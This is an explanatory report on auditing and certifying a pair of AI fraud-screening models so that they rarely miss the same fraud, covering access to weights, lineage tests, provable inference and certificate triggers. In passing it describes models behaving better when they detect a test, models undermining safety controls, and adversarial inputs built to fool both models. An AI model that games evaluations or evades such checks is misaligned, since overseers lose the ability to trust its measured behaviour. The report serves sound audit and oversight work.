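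All but one of these 11 tests had more than 12,000 questions, so a test of 4,575 cases is not unusually large for the field. But the bank has to collect and check its fraud cases, while anyone can download multiple-choice questions with answers. The claims were also less demanding than the bank's, since a margin of two percentage points is ten times the bank's limit on joint misses.

Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that joint failures are unchanged. Singh compared compressed models with their originals 1,707 times using public test results. In 145 of those comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right. If B's provider compresses B and it still misses 3% of frauds, it may miss different ones, including more of those that A misses. This is one reason the certificate needs rules about updates.

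Singh's headline count of claims with too small a test also changed several times. It was one in the first analysis, then rose to five after a second reading of the audit plan, which treated each source's measured difference as if it were its chosen margin. The count fell to four when Singh excluded a claim that the method couldn't score, and returned to one with the uniform two-point margin. Singh had written the plan before looking at the results, but it still left room for these choices. The bank's auditor should therefore write down the limit, the number of joint misses allowed, the rule for grouping related frauds and the treatment of disputed labels before either model processes a case.

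## Does the auditor need the weights, or is an API enough?

An API is enough to measure how often A and B miss the same fraud, because the misses show up in their answers. With only an API, though, the auditor can't reliably tell why the misses coincide, how the pair will do on kinds of fraud that nobody has tested, or even which model answered. If the certificate only states an upper limit on the joint failure rate, the auditor doesn't need to know why the misses coincide, but does need to know that the bank uses the same two models that were tested.

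An API is the connection through which the bank's software sends a payment to a provider's computers and gets a verdict back. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and uses to compute every answer. An auditor who has them can run the model without the provider and watch what happens inside it. In the table, each access level includes the ones above it, and both providers grant it:

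| Access level | How often both models fail in the test | Whether the bank gets the tested models | Why failures coincide | How the pair will do on new kinds of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Yes | No | Hints only | No |
| API with probabilities and fixed versions | Yes, sometimes with fewer queries | Only the providers' promise | Hints only | Near misses give some warning |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, if the bank runs those weights itself | Shows copied weights, but not imitation | Auditor can search for frauds that fool both |
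| Training records | Yes | As above | Shows shared data and teachers, if the records are complete | Suggests which cases to test next |
| Staff and internal systems | Yes | Yes, while the auditor is there | The best evidence available, but still no joint failure rate | Adds faults that the companies already know about |

### The case for stopping at the API

If A and B both clear 2 of 4,575 known frauds, access to their weights won't change that count. It could even mislead the auditor, because a provider's service may add its own instructions and filters to a model, so an auditor who runs the bare weights may test something the bank never uses. Testing through the bank's own account avoids this problem and doesn't require either provider to reveal secrets.

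Some APIs return the probability of each possible answer. If A gives the answer "clean" a 60% probability for a fraudulent payment and picks its answer at random according to those probabilities, the auditor can record 0.6 of a miss instead of sending the payment many times. This doesn't work for models that reason before answering, because the probability depends on the reasoning in that run. Probabilities also show which frauds the models barely caught. A fraud that both caught with 51% confidence might get past both after a small change in wording.

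Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the early case against API-only audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that an auditor with the weights can attack a model more effectively, study how it reaches its answers and retrain it to see what it can do. They also want auditors to see documents, data and internal test results to help decide what to test.

Their argument is strongest for an auditor who is looking for the worst thing a model might do. The bank's auditor mostly wants to count ordinary mistakes on a fair sample of frauds, and an API is enough for that. But criminals also search for payments that get past both models. Ghanem cites experiments in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models had a similar structure. An auditor with only A's weights could calculate which changes to a fraudulent payment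 push A towards "clean", then send the altered payments to B through its API. If many of them got past B as well, the pair would be weaker against a determined criminal than its record on past frauds suggests.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes a broader case for access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points to harm a model can do inside the company developing it before release, and to risks that depend as much on that company's procedures as on the model.

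Much of this matters less to a bank that buys finished models. But Apollo's third concern, that a model may detect a test, still applies. If A makes fewer errors on obvious test cases than on live payments, the measured joint failure rate will be too low. The auditor can reduce this risk through the API by making test payments look like ordinary traffic.

### Six things two models can share

An auditor who wants to explain joint failures needs to know what the models have in common. Ghanem suggests tests for each of the six kinds of shared dependency. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

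| Shared dependency | What it could do to both models | Evidence that could establish it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Give them the same idea of what is normal, or the same planted falsehoods | A comparison of the two datasets; marked text planted in public sources | Providers, who usually keep it secret |
| Lineage | Give them nearly identical errors and the same weakness to attacks | Training records; comparison of weights; similarity of errors | Providers, who often keep it secret |
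| Training procedure and vendor | Give them the same habits, such as what they refuse or which answers they prefer | Training records; tests across vendors; judging answers with the author's name hidden | Providers, who usually keep the details secret |
| Tools and prompts | Expose them to the same faulty settings or hidden instructions | A check of both configurations; harmless planted instructions | Mostly the bank |
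| Method of checking | Leave a gap that another trained model won't fill but a fixed rule might | Failure counts for each class; a list of what the fixed rules cover | The bank |
| Standard that the check is made against | Make both apply the same mistaken definition of fraud | A review by whoever is responsible for the definition; cases that the definition gets wrong | The bank |

The bank can investigate the last three largely by itself, because it wrote most of the prompts, chose to use two trained models and defined fraud. The main exception is any instructions that a provider adds without telling customers.

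The first three are harder because the evidence belongs to the providers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. Makers of open-weight models often name the base model they started from, but the auditor still lacks most of the training data.

An auditor can get around this secrecy, though slowly, by putting an invented fact on a public website and later asking both models about it. If both give the correct answer, both probably trained on text from that site or on copies of it. The test works only on models trained after the fact was posted, so it won't work on models the bank already uses. It also doesn't measure how much the two datasets overlap beyond that one shared source.

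Similar errors can point to shared data too. Ghanem cites a comparison of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. Ghanem attributes this to the public code the models learned from. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the programs alone.

Ghanem predicts that measured overlap in training data, lineage and training procedure will be a much better guide to joint failures than vendor names. To test this, researchers would need training records from many providers and joint failure rates for many pairs of their models. If the prediction is right, training records could help the bank choose a partner for A.

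### Tests of lineage and distillation

A developer can derive one model from another either by training the original's weights further or by distilling it into a new model that imitates its answers, and the two methods leave different evidence.

An auditor can sometimes detect distillation from answers alone. Kuai and colleagues cite research showing that a student model's output often retains traces of its teacher that a tester can recognise even when they can only query the teacher. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 made nearly identical errors in the HELM data, so an auditor with only their answers would also have had good reason to suspect a link.

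Comparing two models' outputs through an API can only give the auditor reason to suspect shared lineage. The models may agree because one learned from the other, because both learned from a third, or because both were trained on the test questions. Ghanem includes the similarity of two models' errors among the tests for shared lineage, but cases that are hard for any model also produce similar errors. If an auditor inferred shared lineage from a high failure correlation, then used the lineage to explain the correlation, the argument would be circular.

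A test that finds no resemblance between two models is even less informative. Kuai and colleagues warn that someone can hide a resemblance by changing a model's wording without changing how it decides. A provider could do this deliberately to conceal its model's origins.

With both sets of weights, an auditor can test directly for copying, because further training usually leaves most weights close to their starting values. Comparing weights won't detect distillation, because a student can differ from its teacher in size and structure, so their weights need not match. To check for distillation, the auditor has to look at training records and talk to the people who prepared the data. Even they may not know, since web text now includes a lot of AI output, and B may have learned from A's answers without anyone intending it.

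Training records also don't show what is running today. Ghanem and Al-Bander count the run-time configuration as part of lineage, including the rules and safety filters that actually loaded. Their example is a software package that silently loads a reduced set of rules, so its name and version no longer describe what it does.

### What probes of the models' internals found

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether looking inside two models makes their errors more independent. It didn't with logistic probes, whose errors were more correlated than those of the models' own answers. With mass-mean probes, and the answers again adjusted to accept claims equally often, the results were:

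| Method | p1·p2 | Correlation term | Joint failure rate | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 0.25 |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% | 0.28 |

The joint failure rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, again almost entirely because of higher accuracy, which accounted for 3.9 points. The correlation between errors rose slightly, though this could be chance. Joint failures fell by about half on questions about common misconceptions, from 21.0% to 10.2%, but hardly changed on simple factual statements.

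This is good evidence against the argument that an auditor needs the weights because two models that give the same wrong answer might still disagree internally in a way a simple probe could detect. It is weaker evidence about probes in general. Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on labelled claims but did not give the models similar help with their answers, so some of the probes' gain in accuracy may come from the labels. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offered it.

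The experiment used the weights to distinguish true from false more accurately, not to trace lineage or search for attacks, so it doesn't show that weights are useless to an auditor. The bank also can't claim the lower rate for its own pair. The bank acts on the models' answers, so a joint failure rate measured with probes would describe a system it doesn't run.

Probes might help with a different problem, finding frauds that both models have cleared. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a claim). It ranked the claims that both models accepted by their likelihood of being shared errors. On the simple factual statements, the top tenth of the ranking contained 78% of the shared errors. When the classifier was trained on other datasets, the top tenth contained only 38%, and in 67 of 428 such transfers the ranking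 was worse than chance. The bank would therefore have to train the classifier on its own frauds.

Even a ranking as good as the best one wouldn't make manual review practical. In the earlier example, about one in 320,000 cleared payments was an unreported fraud. If the top tenth of the ranking contained 78% of those frauds, investigators would still find one fraud in every 41,000 payments they checked. A classifier that read a single model's activations did as well as one that read both, which is more encouraging for an auditor who can get only one provider to cooperate.

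### Which model answered?

An auditor can test B carefully and still certify the wrong model, because the provider may serve a different one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the answers on their way to the user. It adds that output quality is not a reliable way to tell.

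Suppose A and B fail independently, and the bank reaches both through one routing service. For 5% of payments, the service sends both requests to the same cheap model without telling the bank. That model misses 3% of frauds and makes the same mistake both times. A's overall miss rate rises from 2% to 2.05%, and B's stays at 3%. Someone monitoring each model separately would see nothing wrong, but the joint failure rate rises from 0.06% to 0.21%, which is above the bank's limit.

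The simplest remedy is a pinned version, a dated model name that the provider promises will always refer to the same model. The auditor then knows which model the provider agreed to serve, and the bank has grounds for complaint if it gets another. But a pinned version doesn't prove which model ran, and neither do the provider's logs, because the provider can rewrite them.

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, like the one suggested earlier for test sets. Matching hashes show that two sets of weights are identical. This check works well when the bank downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. Behind an API, the bank sees only the hash the provider chooses to send, and can't confirm that the hashed model produced a particular answer. The hash also has to cover the whole system, including the weights, prompts and filters.

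An auditor can't rely on file sizes to detect changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored public web pages and found 298 whose content had changed, 294 of which still had the same number of bytes.

Signed logs are stronger evidence if an outside witness holds a hash of them, because the auditor can then detect later changes to an entry. The provider could still have written a false entry in the first place.

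Secure hardware addresses that gap. The model runs in a sealed part of a processor, which measures the software and configuration it has loaded and signs a report with a protected key. The auditor compares this measurement with the expected one and checks that the answers carry a signature from the same sealed system. If both checks pass, the provider could not have made up the answers unless someone has broken the hardware's security. Ghanem and Al-Bander give this kind of evidence their top grade.

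An audit could run entirely inside such hardware. Each provider would load its model, the auditor would load the test frauds, and the machine would release only four numbers: how many frauds both models caught, only A missed, only B missed, and both missed. Neither provider would see the other's weights or the test cases. The result would apply only to that run, so the bank would need similar proof that its live service uses the same models.

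Another option is cryptography, which doesn't require trusting a chip. Anthropic and its collaborators have built FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to one set of weights and then prove that a given answer came from them, without revealing the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

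That overhead would be manageable for an audit. At the reported speed of 110 tokens per second, one graphics processor would need about 12 hours to prove one model's answers to 4,575 frauds, if each answer took 1,024 tokens. Proving the answers for all of the bank's 100 million payments a year would require about 30 processors running all year for each model. The bank could instead choose past answers at random and demand proofs only for those. If the provider had substituted another model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of detecting the substitution.

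The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, so these figures may not hold for A and B. Anthropic also cautions that the paper, the formally proved protocol and the working code may not match exactly, and recommends checking.

All of these methods can authenticate incomplete evidence. The company that monitored web pages found 74 readings that had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of its instrument. A hash of such a reading is genuine but covers only the beginning of the page. Similarly, a correctly signed log of the bank's test could leave out a hundred frauds on which B's service timed out. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the observation finished, which cases it was meant to cover and what it excluded.

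### Access in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before release. Two leading developers have since given some of them internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

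Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The same reason would apply to much of what an auditor might want to publish about a model's lineage. The auditor might be allowed to report that A and B have no common teacher, but not to publish the evidence.

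METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether METR's findings depend heavily on it. An auditor of a pair of models should insist on the same right, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a conclusion without visible evidence has any evidence behind it.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors and describes a secure on-site environment with rules on scope and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a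 six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests for behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. For the bank's purpose, what the access covers matters more than what it is called. An assessor who works in OpenAI's offices and is allowed to review deception tests may still have no right to see which models' answers went into the training data.

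These projects show that a developer can let outsiders see confidential material without publishing it. As announced, none of them tests whether rival companies' models fail on the same cases.

### Two rivals, two permissions

The auditor can compare what went into A and B only if both providers cooperate. If A's provider opens all its records and B's opens none, the auditor learns a lot about A but can't work out what the two models share. So either provider can block the comparison, and each may worry about showing its secrets to an auditor who will also visit its competitor.

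VentureBeat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, have tested each other's models for safety problems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR now has arrangements inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is an obvious candidate to compare their training records. It would need both companies' permission to use what it learned at one in its work on the other, and nothing in the announcements suggests that it has that permission.

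The companies could reveal less by giving the auditor only hashes of their training documents. The auditor could then count the matches without reading any text and get a rough minimum for the overlap between the two datasets. The count would miss documents that differ by a single character, and it would depend on both companies submitting complete lists. It also wouldn't show how much the shared documents matter for fraud screening.

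If only one provider agrees to share its weights, the auditor can still measure the joint failure rate through both APIs and use those weights to search for attacks that might also fool the other model. The auditor should record the pair's lineage as unknown, even if the provider that agreed has disclosed everything it has.

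## What should the certificate contain, and when should it lapse?

The certificate for A and B should fit on one page and describe exactly what the auditor tested. It should lapse when the bank switches to a new version of either model, and after six months in any case. The bank can rerun the models often, but it will struggle to find enough new frauds to test them on.

### A model certificate

This is what the bank's certificate might look like, with invented dates and results:

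| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A and B both clear the same fraudulent payment in less than 0.2% of cases. The limit applies separately to stolen cards and hijacked accounts, with 95% confidence for each |
| Models | A, version of 12 January 2026; B, version of 3 February 2026 |
| Configuration | Prompts, tools and settings as filed, with their hashes. Neither model sees the other's verdict, and a payment goes through only if both clear it |
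| Permitted use | Screening this bank's retail payments |
| Test cases | 4,575 frauds of each class from March to October 2026, no two from the same campaign. The auditor drew them from the bank's records and the sector's shared set |
| Dropped cases | 38, because investigators disagreed about the label |
| Access level | APIs with fixed versions; neither provider disclosed its model's lineage |
| Not covered | Other kinds of fraud, frauds that nobody reported, deliberate attacks on the models |
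| Earlier attempts | None |
| Audit grades | Control 2, tools 1, evidence 2 |
| Auditor's fee | Paid by the bank |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, unless a trigger suspends it earlier |
| Signed | The named person at the certification body who made the decision and could have refused |

The results go on the same page:

| Result | Stolen cards | Hijacked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A missed | 92 (2.0%) | 95 (2.1%) |
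| B missed | 137 (3.0%) | 130 (2.8%) |
| Both missed | 2 (0.04%) | 3 (0.07%) |
| Both would miss, if independent | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 95% upper bound on the joint failure rate | 0.138% | 0.169% |
| Genuine payments held | 84 of 20,000 (0.42%), both classes together | |

The limits come from the €100,000 a year the bank is willing to lose. With 90,000 stolen-card frauds averaging €200 and 10,000 hijacked accounts averaging €3,200, a joint failure rate of 0.2% in each class would cost €36,000 and €64,000 respectively. The pair has to pass both tests, so a pair that exceeds either limit has at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate.

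The last row is there because two models that held every payment would never miss a fraud. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise ask auditors who report their own tools' detection rate to report the false-alarm rate too, since a tool can detect every fault by flagging everything.

The bank and its regulator need more detail than the public does. The public version of the certificate should leave out the models' names, because a criminal who knew them could buy access to both models and search for payments that both would clear.

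| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| Public | The bank's name, the claim, the dates, whether the certificate is valid or suspended, who paid, and the audit grades |
| Bank | The full page, and a summary of the kinds of fraud that both models missed |
| Regulator | All of that, plus case-by-case results, disputed labels, failed attempts and anything the providers disclosed in confidence |

### What the signature promises

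Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "the joint failure rate is below 0.2%." For limited assurance, they do less work, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

The 95% in the confidence bound accounts only for chance in which frauds were sampled, and it doesn't correspond to either level. The level of assurance depends on how thoroughly someone checked the sample, the labels and the model versions.

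For reasonable assurance, the bank's auditor would draw the cases, run both models through the bank's account and have investigators recheck the labels. For limited assurance, the auditor might just read the bank's own test report and ask about anything odd. The first certificate needs reasonable assurance because a cursory check can easily miss problems. Limited assurance is enough for a quarterly confirmation that the bank hasn't changed anything on the page.

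ISO/IEC 42006, the AI standard for certification bodies, doesn't fit this job. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (IEC, 2025). A body that meets ISO/IEC 42006 should be able to judge how the bank manages AI, but may not know how to test two models for joint failures.

ISO/IEC 17065 is a better fit, because it applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. Under it, nobody who took part in the evaluation can decide on the certificate, and the body has to act when a change affects the certification. The body still needs a published requirement to certify against, and nobody seems to have written one for pairs of models.

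### Grading the auditor

An auditor's own AI tools can hide joint failures. Suppose the auditor uses a model to look for genuine payments mislabelled as fraud, and this model has the same weakness as A and B. It will judge some of the frauds that A and B both missed to be genuine payments. If the auditor then drops those cases as labelling errors, those joint failures won't be counted.

Audit firms may not notice such problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review in which the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

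Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The audited system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the provider |
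| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud | The provider, by inventing a record before an outside witness has its hash |
| 3 | An outside party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and no data feed | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved pass has to defeat only one safeguard. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator therefore gets 0 overall if it uses the audited system's model to review logs which that system wrote.

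The bank's audit firm gets 2 for control because the bank pays it. It gets 1 for tools because it checked labels with another company's model, and the providers of A and B won't disclose lineage. The evidence gets 2 because an outside witness holds hashes of the records. That makes the overall grade 1. The firm could probably raise its grade for tools by having people check the labels and a simple script count the misses, provided neither the people nor the script get data from the same feed as A and B.

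The lowest grade can be misleading, though. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often audits with different grades would catch and report a fault that the audited system had missed. For the kind of fault each audit is worst at catching, an internal team with the top grades for tools and evidence succeeds 51.6% of the time, while an outside firm with 2 on every scale succeeds 45.8% of the time. Yet the internal team's overall grade is 1 and the outside firm's is 2.

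The lowest-grade rule assumes that a 2 means the same on every scale, and nobody has measured whether it does. Averaging the grades would be worse, because in the same calculations the average overstates the assurance for 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. The certificate should show all three grades so that readers don't have to rely on the overall one.

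Nearly all of these percentages follow from assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, a firm paid by the audited organisation 90%, and an independently appointed auditor 100%. They also assume that 90% of an auditor's misses share a cause with the system's at grade 0 for tools, 70% at grade 1 and 5% at grade 3. Only the grade 2 figure, 46%, is based on a measurement, which comes from Kohli's panel.

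They estimate that an internal team using the audited system's own model would catch and report only 5.9% of the faults visible in the provider's logs. Varying two of the assumptions changes that estimate to between 2.0% and 15.7%. Their conclusion that such a team can't detect an operator who rewrites the logs is better supported, because ordinary logs would show no trace of the rewriting.

The grades don't include the scope declaration that Ghanem and Al-Bander want on every important record. If a record lacks one, the auditor can't use it to support a conclusion about anything beyond the observations it contains. The audit report also gives the share of important records that have a scope declaration.

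The certification body, not the auditor, should assign the grades. A company called Certisyn applied the scales to its own published records and gave itself a 2 for control. But reviewing one's own work scores 0 on that scale, as Certisyn's report acknowledges.

### Who should pay

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The trial covered 473 factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The existing rules already looked strict, since an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But audits often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors were probably making up the readings.

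The researchers put about half the factories under new rules. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Other factories reported paying 24,000 on average. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' closely.

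Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

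Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements, for example, do little good if factories can still choose the most lenient auditor.

Banks could adopt all of these measures. A sector body would collect the fees, assign auditors at random and pay them enough to do the work. Repeat tests would be easier than in Gujarat, because a second firm could rerun all 9,150 frauds on the same model versions. Investigators could then recheck a random fifth of the labels, including those of dropped cases. If the auditor had wrongly relabelled six joint misses as genuine payments, the investigators would have a 74% chance of catching at least one.

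The regulator should also check whether a suspicious number of certificates report exactly four joint misses, the most that the test allows. If so, some auditors are probably finding a reason to drop a fifth. Random assignment of auditors might work less well for AI, since few firms can do these tests and a bank would soon get to know all of them.

### What should end a certificate

Ghanem recommends measuring independence again whenever either model is replaced or fine-tuned, or the vendor changes. The bank's certificate needs a few more triggers:

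| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New version of A or B, or fine-tuning of either | Full test on new frauds before the bank switches |
| Changed prompt, tool or data source | Partial retest before the change goes live |
| A and B start to share a supplier | Update the outage plan if it is only a host; partial retest if it supplies data or tools |
| News that A and B learned from the same teacher model | Keep the certificate, but test more kinds of fraud |
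| Hijacked accounts exceed 14% of frauds | Recalculate the losses and tighten the limits |
| A new kind of fraud appears | List it as not covered until the auditor has enough cases |
| Customers report nine joint misses in a month | Suspend the certificate and investigate |
| 31 May 2027 | Full test |

A new version needs a full test even if it is clearly better than the old one. Suppose the new version of A misses 70 of the 4,575 stolen-card frauds instead of 92, but B also misses 20 of those 70. A's provider can truthfully advertise an improvement even though the joint failure rate has risen from 0.04% to 0.44%.

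News about a shared teacher is different, because neither model has changed. If B learned from A's answers all along, the test's record of joint misses is still correct. But the bank should now be more worried about frauds the auditor didn't test, because B may well have copied A's mistakes on those too.

The 14% trigger comes from the upper confidence bounds on the two joint failure rates. At those rates, the bank would lose about €79,000 a year with the present mix of frauds. Hijacked accounts cost much more than stolen cards, so the loss would reach €100,000 if hijacked accounts rose to 14% of frauds. The auditor can calculate this without new tests.

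A single joint miss can't be a trigger, because even an independent pair would miss about 60 frauds a year together. If customers report 60% of those, the bank would receive about three reports a month. A pair at the limit of 0.2% would produce about ten. If the trigger is nine reports in a month, an independent pair would cause a false alarm about once in 20 years, while a pair at the limit would reach the trigger in two months out of three.

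The bank should also make a named person outside the team that runs A and B responsible for reporting when a trigger has occurred, because that team has little reason to volunteer for another audit.

### How regulators handle changes

The EU and the US have both had to decide when a changed AI system needs a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the wording of the AI Act before the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system needs one after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out and had assessed in advance don't count. (The bank's fraud screen isn't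 high-risk, so it could only borrow these rules.)

The definition leaves it unclear whether many ordinary changes count as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer might adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, or the vendor might replace the underlying model. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on how broad the provider's first assessment was.

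Another of CERRE's examples is closer to the bank's problem. A hospital uses four AI systems, one of which estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A routine update makes those estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The provider had declared the update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But another system uses the estimates to trigger alarms on the ward, and it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. A rule that applies to one system at a time can miss this, and it would also miss an improvement to A that increased its overlap with B.

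The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get changes approved in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and their possible effects. The FDA wants each plan to cover only a few specific changes, with the pass marks set beforehand and the test data kept separate.

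In one example from the FDA, a device highlights possible cancers in images taken with a special drug. The plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The maker retrains the model and finds it 20% faster and equally accurate, so it can release the new version without applying again. To use the device with a different dose of the drug, the maker has to submit a new application, because the plan doesn't mention changing the dose.

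The FDA's method suits the bank better than the EU's because it fixes the test before anyone sees the result. But a device maker plans its own changes, while the bank doesn't know what A's provider will put in the next version, so the bank can agree only the test in advance. For example, the certificate could allow the bank to switch to a new version of A once an auditor has run it with B on 4,575 new frauds of each class and found no more than four joint misses in either class.

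The FDA also asks makers to assess the combined effect of all their planned changes. The bank should do the same with prompt edits by comparing each new prompt with the one on the certificate. If it compared each prompt only with the previous one, many harmless-looking edits could add up to a large change.

### Can a certificate outlive its models?

New versions now arrive much faster than the bank could test them. In February 2026, OpenAI reported its contamination tests on GPT-5.2. By late November, it had released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, about one every two months. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, five months after Fable 5.

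If A changed every two months and B every five, and the bank always used the latest versions, no certificate would last longer than two months. The bank would need about eight full tests a year, which would take 36,600 hijacked-account frauds. It sees only 10,000 a year, enough for at most two tests even if each fraud came from a different campaign.

The old version of a model usually remains available after a new one is released, so the bank can keep A and B fixed for six months, but it will then be using old models. In the model certificate, A is already more than ten months old on the day of issue, because the auditor had to wait for enough frauds that neither model could have seen in training. A shared set of frauds from many banks would shorten the wait.

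The bank also needs each provider to promise to keep the tested version available until the certificate expires. A provider may still be unable to keep that promise, as Anthropic's customers found when the US government's order led the company to switch off Fable 5.

### Retesting cheaply, and retesting until the pair passes

Smaller changes don't always need a full test. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. If the bank changes only B's prompt, A still misses the same 187 frauds in the test set, 92 with stolen cards and 95 with hijacked accounts. Running B only on those misses then takes 187 queries, instead of the 18,300 needed to run both models on every fraud. Updating the certificate's other figures for B would require running B on the remaining cases too.

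The shortcut works only if the people who wrote the new prompt haven't seen the 187 frauds. It isn't safe for a new version of B, because B's provider received all the test cases through its API and may have trained on them.

If the bank can retest at little cost, it will be tempted to keep trying until the pair passes. A pair whose joint failure rate for stolen cards is exactly 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing that test. If the bank makes a pointless edit to a prompt after each failure and tries again on new frauds, the pair has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. At a joint failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 2%, so repeated testing mostly helps pairs that are close to the limit.

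The auditor can limit the risk by making each new attempt harder to pass. The first attempt has a 5% risk of passing a pair at the limit, the second 2.5%, the third 1.25% and so on, which keeps the total below 10% however often the bank tries. A test that allows no joint misses then needs 1,497 frauds on the first attempt, 1,843 on the second and 2,189 on the third. A scheduled renewal doesn't count as another attempt if the pair passed last time.

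Auditors should register each test with the certification body before they run it, so that the bank can't hide attempts made with other audit firms. After a failed test, they should use new frauds for the next one, even if only a prompt has changed. Otherwise the bank could try twenty prompts on the same 187 frauds and keep the one with the fewest joint misses, even though that prompt might do no better than the others on next month's frauds.

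## Would requiring certification be worth it?

A general certification requirement would probably not be worth it. Certifying every pair of AI models would cost many firms more than the shared errors it prevented, and nobody could issue a certificate where failures must be extremely rare. A requirement makes most sense for a few uses in which errors are common enough to be counted and harm people who had no say in choosing the models. Elsewhere, regulators would probably achieve more by testing the models themselves and by requiring a fallback that uses no AI.

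### Five policies compared

| Policy | Outages | Shared errors | Deliberate attacks | Cost and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require two providers, without measurement | Helps, unless both go down together | Little effect | Little effect if one trick fools both | Easy to enforce; firms pay to run a second model |
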